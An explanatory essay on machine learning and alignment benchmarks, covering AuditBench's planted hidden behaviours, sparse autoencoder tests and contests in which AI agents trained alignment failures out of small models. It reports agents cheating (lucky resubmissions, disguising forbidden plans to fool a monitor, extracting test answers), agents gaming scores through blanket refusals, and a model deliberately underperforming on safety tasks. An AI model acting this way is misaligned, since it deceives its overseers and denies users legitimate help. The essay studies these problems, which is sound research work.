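The vote's error rate is generally of order ε², a large improvement on ε, but more rounds may not reduce it further. Each round adds another group of mistakes to the mixture, so every group becomes a smaller part of it. In a mixture of 20 equal parts, a model with a 1% error rate overall could have a 20% error rate on one part, so a new model can lose what earlier models had learned. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds from three upwards, however the organisers weight the parts, there are problems on which the error rate may never fall below order ε². This is a worst case, but their simulations on two popular data sets suggest that progress can stall in practice too.

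Wrong labels can gradually fill a dynamic benchmark, which collects examples that models get wrong. If 1% of the labels are wrong and a model gives the right answer every time, the only "mistakes" left to collect are the mislabelled examples. Organisers can reach an error rate of order ε³ by running several dynamic benchmarks and feeding their combined results into another, but this is much more complicated.

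### Faster and narrower

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks sped up progress in AI research but reduced the variety of methods researchers pursue. They draw on interviews, archives and publication counts.

Their evidence for the gain in speed comes from DARPA's first speech tests. In 1987 BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The model narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon system that relied on hand-written rules, and the next year, when five more teams took part, it won clearly. Researchers had argued about the two approaches for years without settling the question. The tests let them compare the two without first agreeing on a theory of language or intelligence.

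According to Koch and Peterson, the focus on accuracy crowded out other qualities. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which made it easy to spot a method that needed little data. Later papers mostly gave a table of final accuracies instead. Until about 2012, several kinds of method competed, including decision trees, whose reasoning a person can follow. From 2013, publications on neural networks rose steeply, while those on other methods stayed level even though the field was growing fast. If a researcher needs a record score to publish in a leading venue, the safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly, often by making it larger. The resulting networks use a lot of electricity and are hard to explain.

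They make a similar point about AlphaFold. It predicts the shape of a folded protein, but biologists are no closer to understanding how the protein folds into that shape. CASP's score measures the accuracy of the predicted shape, so explaining the folding process could not raise it.

*Position* (2026), an essay arguing that machine learning research should centre on ideas rather than scores, cites evidence that which method scores highest often depends more on the choice of test than on the method, an effect known as the "benchmark lottery".

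Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by pointing to their results. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in its announcement of his book, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet even though statisticians had recommended locking them away, yet the rankings were still useful. Hardt's evidence is a good answer to the lottery objection, at least for image classification. The network designs that Salaudeen and Hardt compared ranked in the same order on ImageNet and on ImageNot, which has very different pictures. That would not have happened if ImageNet's winners had owed their success to that one data set.

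It does not answer Koch and Peterson, because both data sets rank designs by accuracy. A method that needed a tenth of the training data, or whose reasoning a doctor could check, would not rank higher on either data set for that reason.

However, benchmarks may not have been the main cause of the narrowing. Koch and Peterson also mention that neural networks could exploit graphics cards and very large data sets far better than rival methods could, and that a few technology companies had the money to build ever larger networks. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because we have no history of AI without benchmarks to compare with. Shared tests also promoted two unfashionable methods, hidden Markov models in 1987 and neural networks in 2012, when neural networks had been out of favour for about a decade.

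The narrow approach is still producing results. The recent successes of language models that Kelly and colleagues list include a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and help with computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. François Chollet, a prominent software developer, had earlier told Koch and Peterson that the returns from making models larger had been diminishing for years. Koch and Peterson themselves conceded that progress towards general AI was perhaps the best argument for the monoculture, but they think it is impossible to say whether such a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge than open-ended research.

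Organisers could encourage more variety by also ranking methods on how much training data or electricity they need, so that a method could rank first for using less. But Allouah and Duchi found that leaderboards with many criteria are easier to overfit.

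## Which shared tasks does alignment research have, and what have they settled?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Many of their claims have the form "this tool finds hidden goals", which is hard to test on an ordinary language model. If an auditor finds nothing, either the tool has failed or the model has no hidden goals. If the auditor reports a hidden goal, nobody can look up whether the report is right, because people cannot read a model's goals from its parameters the way they can label spam or photographs.

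Researchers therefore train a model to have a known flaw, such as flattering every user, and to deny it when asked. Then they give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. Researchers call such a model a model organism, borrowing biologists' term for a species that stands in for others in the laboratory. Because they know what the flaw is, they can count how often auditors with a given tool find it.

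### Four teams and one model

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues organised an auditing game of this kind, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises. A red team trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting known biases in reward models, the programs that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. The red team then trained the model not to reveal this objective. Blue teams who did not know the objective investigated the model with behavioural tests, tools for examining its internal activity, and searches of its training data.

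Three of the four blue teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). The fourth had no access to the training data and failed.

The game showed that people can discover a goal that a model has learned to conceal, at least if they have the model's training data. It is much weaker evidence about which tools work. Only one team lacked the data, and that team may have failed for some other reason. The organisers also could not repeat the game with the same people, who now knew the answer.

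### 56 models and an automatic auditor

AuditBench, released by Sheshadri and colleagues in February 2026, replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. It covers 14 behaviours, some of which, such as flattery, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

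The team planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Two copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The team then trained every copy not to confess, using a milder method on one copy of each pair and a more effective method on the other. All 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama.

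The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The team ran every pairing of target model and configuration 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

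Three of the tools get the target to write something other than an ordinary reply. With text completion, the target continues raw text, and with user sampling, it writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes many varied inputs and the auditor receives all the results together.

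| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri, a program that runs test conversations from set scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

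Tools that examine the target's internals did worse than the scaffolded ones. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which a person can interpret. The logit lens converts the activity partway through the computation into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Neither helped much on any type of model.

There were exceptions for single behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the behaviour in eight, after noticing features related to AI governance and asking about policy. But it succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded text completion, and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

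The results establish a large and varied set of prompts as the starting point for auditing a model with an agent like this one. The order of the top three tools is less certain, because the 896 runs behind each percentage cover only 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and at least some of the published results include those models. They tuned against quick checks of each tool's output rather than the final success rate, which limits overfitting but does not rule it out.

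### Evidence the auditor did not use

Some tools produced good evidence that did not help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often ignored a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditing agent never tried it. Scaffolding probably helped so much because it did this work for the agent.

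Other tools distracted the auditor. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor then investigated those faults. With Petri, the auditor read summaries of earlier conversations and questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

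Finally, the auditor could have the right evidence and still not guess the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by picking out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

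A researcher who tests a tool only by checking whether its output contains the answer will therefore overrate it. But a score on AuditBench depends on both the tool and the agent using it. A more capable agent might make better use of the same features, so the low score of sparse autoencoders does not show that the information was missing.

### One ranking is not enough

The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%.

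The ranking also changed. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the other half of the models. The document-trained models learned their behaviour by predicting documents, so asking them to continue a document may reproduce the training material itself. Part of the tool's success may therefore come from how the team planted the flaw.

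If AuditBench had contained only its 14 hardest models, no tool would have beaten plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools would have done worse than plain chat. The ranking of auditing tools changed across four ways of training the same 14 behaviours, whereas image classifiers kept their order from ImageNet to ImageNot. An overall ranking therefore averages over an arbitrary mixture of models, and nobody knows which part of the mixture is most like a future model with a real hidden goal. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which scores interpretability tools in a similar way, also warns that results can vary with how researchers trained the flaw into a model and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

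Other groups have since run their own methods on AuditBench. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty-steering tool that found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained models. On the same models, the original honesty-steering tool found it in 35% to 39% of runs, and chat alone in 42% to 44%. So the earlier poor score reflected one version of honesty steering. The new tool did about as well as scaffolded text completion on these models, but the paper did not test it on the conversation-trained ones, where most tools fail.

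A second group checked the planted flaws before using them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The researchers set two conditions in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed the unmodified Qwen's by clearly more than 20 points. Only seven of the 13 passed, and the group's own method worked on all seven. The conditions were strict, and the main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, but if a planted behaviour rarely appears, an auditor can miss it for reasons that have little to do with the tool.

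### What a sparse autoencoder is supposed to do

Sparse autoencoders have received more shared testing than any other alignment tool discussed here. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A single number in such a list rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list x as a much longer list h, in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs x from h. In the basic design, training minimises

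‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in h and so pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting how hard. Each entry of h is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature represents one readable idea, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and usually have another language model write a label for it.

Nobody knows the true list of ideas inside a language model, so researchers can't check the features against it. Three benchmarks published in 2025 handled this problem differently. AxBench tested whether the features were useful for two practical tasks, SAEBench measured several properties that good features should have, and MIB checked whether changing the features changed the model's answers as predicted.

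### AxBench: steering and detecting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) evaluates methods on two tasks, steering and concept detection. Steering means altering a model's activations while it answers, for instance to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a reply about something else. A language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Concept detection means using the activations to judge whether a text contains a concept. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing earns 0.5.

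Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of four places, two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models from Google.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking the model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by AxBench's makers | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
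| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words in the text | not applicable | 0.914 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks. It takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

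The comparison was not quite equal, because the other trained methods learned from up to 144 labelled examples per concept, while the sparse autoencoder had only its ready-made labels. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels explain most of that failure. But a program that only counts words scored 0.914 without using anything from inside the model, which suggests that the detection test was too easy to reveal much about the model's internals.

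Choosing SAE features with examples did not help with steering. In reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that researchers had been choosing features by the texts that activate them, which hardly predict how well a feature steers. Choosing features by their effect on the model's output closed most of the gap with the better methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. With features from several of the forums, steering came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen found that selecting features by their effect on output made only a modest difference, so the two replies differ on the cause.

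Their comparison is also weak because they compared their result on new concepts with LoRA's old score on the original ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, possibly because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher too. They also noticed that the AI judge sometimes gave a zero for the concept when the reply plainly contained it.

Jørgensen and Hansen concede that prompting still won, but they object that it is a hard standard, since developers train models to follow prompts. They see steering mainly as a way to check what a feature means. AxBench settled that prompting works better than steering for getting a cooperative model to talk about a given subject, but researchers still disagree about how much of the original failure was due to the autoencoders and how much to their labels.

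### SAEBench: which autoencoder is best?

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) mainly compared sparse autoencoders with one another. Developers had proposed many designs and mostly judged them by how accurately they reconstruct activations for a given number of active features. The team trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics.

Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of performance on the other metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals but did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity. One of these metrics measures absorption, in which a feature fails to respond to an arbitrary subset of the inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for "starts with S" might respond to 95% of such words but not the rest,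 because other features respond to those instead.

This gave people who design autoencoders a good reason to stop relying on reconstruction alone, but it did not help anyone decide whether to use an autoencoder at all. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks, which they kept for coverage.

A year later one of SAEBench's own makers tested its metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of them in three ways:

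- **Repeated scoring.** Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. On one setting of a metric called targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 before the gap meant anything.
- **Scores during training.** Two metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, fell as training went on at some settings, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.
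- **Artificial activations.** Chanin trained autoencoders on artificial data built from 16,384 known features, which supplied the missing answer key. When the test removed many features at once, autoencoders that had recovered the true features better tended to score worse on spurious correlation removal.

Both faulty metrics are among the five on which Matryoshka autoencoders had led, so the case for that design now rests mostly on the other three. The metrics can distinguish very different designs, but they are less reliable for small changes to existing ones, which make up most published improvements. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several metrics a different variant scored best in each round. The most reliable metric was a newer version that uses 113 data sets instead of the original's five, but even it did not reliably distinguish close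 variants.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders in which either the features' directions or their patterns of activity were fixed at random. These scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these metrics do not show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, which also makes earlier good results on them weaker evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey of the field, still list evaluation and benchmarking among its open problems.

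### MIB: copying activity from one sum to another

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular piece of information. In the sum 17 + 25, for example, the units add up to 12, so a person carries a one and gets 42. A researcher might believe that the model also computes a carry, and use some method to find the features that hold it. The test runs the model on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and copies the activity of those features into the run on 17 + 25. If the features do hold the carry, the model should now answer 32.

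The score is the share of such pairs in which the answer changes as predicted. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over the models' layers. "Neurons" are the raw numbers in the activations. A program learned from training examples which neurons or autoencoder features to copy. Distributed alignment search instead uses the examples to construct new directions to copy.

| Information to find | Distributed alignment search | Neurons | Autoencoder features | All activity at that point |
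|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent (Gemma 2) | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| A city's country (Gemma 2) | 57% | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| Position of the right answer to a science question (Gemma 2) | 76% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
| The same (Llama 3.1) | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| The carry in addition (Llama 3.1) | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

Distributed alignment search was bound to have an advantage, since it builds its features for each question. Comparing autoencoder features with neurons is more informative, because neurons are already part of the model. The autoencoder features were no better than the neurons, and often worse.

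For a researcher who already knows what information to look for, this is strong evidence against using a sparse autoencoder, and it is consistent with AxBench's results. But people also use autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for. Neither AxBench nor MIB tests this use, because both begin with a named concept. AuditBench comes closest to testing it, and autoencoders gave little benefit there. However, that result comes from a single agent, which often failed to follow up on the leads they produced.

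Low scores on MIB can also be ambiguous. Every method did badly on the carry, and no better than chance on Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may not compute a carry at all. No one built one into them, so a low score could mean either that the method failed or that the model had no carry to find.

### Entries from other teams

MIB is the closest of these benchmarks to the common task framework. Its makers published training data and a public test set, kept a private test set for the official scores, and opened two leaderboards. The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop then held a contest on MIB, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Only four teams entered, with ten methods between them, but the first DARPA speech test had only two sites. The scoring was automatic, but the organisers were not entirely neutral, because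 Arad and Belinkov had helped to make MIB and belonged to one of the competing teams.

Three of the teams competed at finding circuits, the small parts of a network that can do a task almost as well as the whole. Several of their methods matched or beat the best earlier ones, but no team won overall. Different teams did best on the two metrics, and most methods have scores for only some of the models and tasks. One metric favours circuits that help the model get the right answer, while the other favours circuits that imitate the whole model, including components that hurt its performance.

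The fourth team entered the track on locating information and improved on distributed alignment search by transforming the activations in more complicated ways. This raised the score on Llama 3.1 from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any information, even information the model does not represent. A method could then score higher by learning to compute the answer itself, and researchers would need further controls to detect this.

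## What happened when AI agents competed on alignment benchmarks?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes contests that produced far more methods than the first contest on MIB (1,601 compared with ten) because the contestants were AI agents. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August.

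These agents had to train a flaw out of a model, whereas AuditBench and MIB test tools for finding things inside one. Chen and colleagues chose ten flaws, which they call alignment failures, that public benchmarks already measure. They include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating something the model privately knows to be false), jailbreaks (helping with a harmful request because it is disguised) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document). For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that already behaved badly enough to leave plenty of room for improvement, so nobody had to plant the flaw.

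### How a contest worked

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. Other agents had already searched the literature and written a survey of known methods. Each contestant then repeated four steps:

1. It read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper.
2. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the program and approved or rejected it.
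3. The program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the result went onto the leaderboard with the code.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted and how the untrained model had scored, but they never saw a test question.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

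share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The leaderboard ranked methods by the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Three invented methods show the effect:

| Method | Share closed on each benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
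| Uneven | 90%, 90%, 10% | 63% | 43% |
| Ignores one benchmark | 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

An ordinary average would put the method with even gains last, but the geometric mean puts it first. Any benchmark that does not improve reduces the whole score to zero, so an agent cannot win by mastering only the easiest tests. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average, and a score near 50% on 200 examples has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a method that slightly improves every benchmark could still get zero through bad luck.

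### The safeguards

Most of the study's safeguards correspond to a known way for a benchmark to mislead:

| Safeguard | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Agents submit a trained model, and only the evaluator can read the test items | Contamination, and working out test answers from the scores |
| The monitor rejects programs that use benchmark data | Contamination |
| The monitor rejects training data written by Claude or any larger model | A gain that comes from copying a better model |
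| Several benchmarks with different formats, combined by geometric mean | Training on the test task |
| Tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following | A model that seems safe because it has become useless |
| A held-out benchmark that the agents never see | Adaptive overfitting to the other benchmarks |
| Agents must finish the paper on a method before they see its result | Explanations made up to fit the result |
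| Researchers read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark | Wrong answer keys, and tests that measure something else |

An agent can overfit a benchmark without seeing its test examples, because adaptive overfitting requires only scores. Chen and colleagues' claim that this is impossible is therefore too strong. Their agents saw every method's score on every benchmark, which is more than the per-task feedback that Allouah and Duchi's router attack exploited. The results on the held-out benchmarks are therefore better evidence than the leaderboard.

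The test of general abilities was also weak. It disqualified a model only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning models passed, even though all ten got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any single drop might be due to chance, but drops in all ten are hard to explain that way.

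### Did the gains carry over?

Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. On the held-out benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

Some held-out benchmarks were more demanding than others. The one for prompt injection had the model act as an agent with tools, which none of the scored benchmarks did. The one for power seeking used new games from the same collection of text adventures. Each held-out benchmark tested the same kind of misbehaviour as the scored benchmarks. For example, they did not test whether a model trained not to lie under pressure would also refuse an instruction to lie.

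The researchers then applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. For each failure, they had picked the leading method with the best held-out score. Because they had used the held-out benchmark to choose the methods, they needed a different test to evaluate them, so they used Petri, the auditing program that also appears in AuditBench. Another Claude model played the user, invented a new scenario, talked to the target for one, three or five turns, and rated the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and length of conversation.

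For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the leaderboard:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception (lower is safer) | Prompt injection (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods with middling benchmark scores were about as safe in conversation as the winners, so most of the competition at the top added little or no conversational safety. This may be extremal Goodhart, where benchmarks stop tracking good behaviour near the top of the scale. But the small models may also have been behaving about as safely as they could. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure and leave the question open.

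### Training against one benchmark

The researchers tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by giving one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other benchmarks that prompt-injection teams normally had to improve, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model did worse on the second than before training.

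The researchers repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. All three teams raised their scores, but when the researchers ran each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not trained for, the average change was close to zero.

The jailbreak teams also found that they could easily score well by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The researchers had added a check for this, and on HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, the methods that failed it closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

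Agents were just as prone to rely on refusal when they worked on ten failures at once. In a week-long contest on a model with 32 billion parameters, scored by Petri, the top submission got 48.0, and the top submission that passed every check got 21.6. Every submission that scored between those two failed the refusal check. Without that check, a model that was less likely to help with harmless requests would have won.

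Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on Petri with about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Petri was both the target and the test, so this result lacks the independent check that the main contests had.

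### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and trained a model with each one three times.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The size of the lead depends on whether one compares averages or best methods. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

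The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap under the geometric mean. A human idea that improved two benchmarks but slightly worsened a third scored zero, while an agent whose idea had the same result could see which benchmark had failed and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general abilities.

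The agents' figure is also biased upwards, as the authors point out, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. With a standard error of 3 points per score, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high on average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score only about 3 points too high. The bias is smaller when methods differ in quality, but it still favours whoever makes more attempts.

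The agents' ideas may not have been very different from the human ones. On deception, the best human proposal and the agents' winner both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The researchers also started 30 new contests from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents' advantage probably came mostly from repeated testing. Each agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

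Like the researchers Koch and Peterson describe, the agents soon settled on a few methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Cheating

After the contests, another monitor read the record of each of the 1,601 attempts, including the agent's written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Some involved more than one kind:

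- In 26 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This exploits the same chance error as entering several copies of one model in Chatbot Arena.
- In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. This is training on the test task, which the contest's rules forbade.
- In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. This is adversarial Goodhart, aimed at the referee instead of the score, and where the plan involved benchmark data it was also attempted contamination.

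Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None became one of the winning methods the study reported.

The true rate may be higher, since the monitor counted only the cheating it recognised. The same model did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

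All these checks test for scores that are too high, but an agent could also hold back good ideas. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), a LessWrong post by frmsaul, notes that OpenAI caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks.

Agents also cheat when the goal is to improve a model's abilities rather than its safety. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten hours to train a language model for a benchmark, and any agent caught cheating gets the untrained model's score. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), some agents trained on the test set, and others downloaded a model already trained to follow instructions.

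### The earlier contest

Wen and Kirchner had already worked on a similar study, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarised in April. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model represents people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

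The metric was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The two authors could test and revise their work, unlike the 28 researchers in August, but they only adjusted existing methods.

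The result of 0.97 comes from a test set that the agents could query as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues say that it was in effect a validation set. They checked two of the methods on other data, and Anthropic's summary gives the results:

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Their second best | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The 0.47 was still about twice the human result on coding. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method tested in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect they adapted it poorly, and conclude that the agents' methods tend to exploit quirks of the data and models used to develop them.

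The agents cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. Some trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result, and built the next model from it. Others extracted test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. They used this method only on the five items they were least sure of. The August contest prevented it by having agents submit trained models instead of lists of answers.

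Limiting the number of submissions did not help much. The agents stopped cheating only when they were limited to about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, they used their submissions more carefully.

Agents also found other ways to avoid the problem that the benchmark was supposed to pose. In mathematics, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so a method could select it without using the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries. But Wen and colleagues found that methods based on patterns in the data also did well on test questions from a different source or of a different difficulty, because those questions had the same patterns. They recommend testing on entirely new data sets.

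### The authors' limits

Chen and colleagues first published their study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", a narrower claim that reflects the limits they state. The results cover only failures that a benchmark or an automatic audit can measure, and both only approximate how a model behaves in real use. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Failures that emerge only over days of work would take much longer to test than the half-hour training runs in these contests.

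The authors did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The 28 researchers may not represent the best in the field, since people at leading laboratories could have more time and resources to develop an idea.

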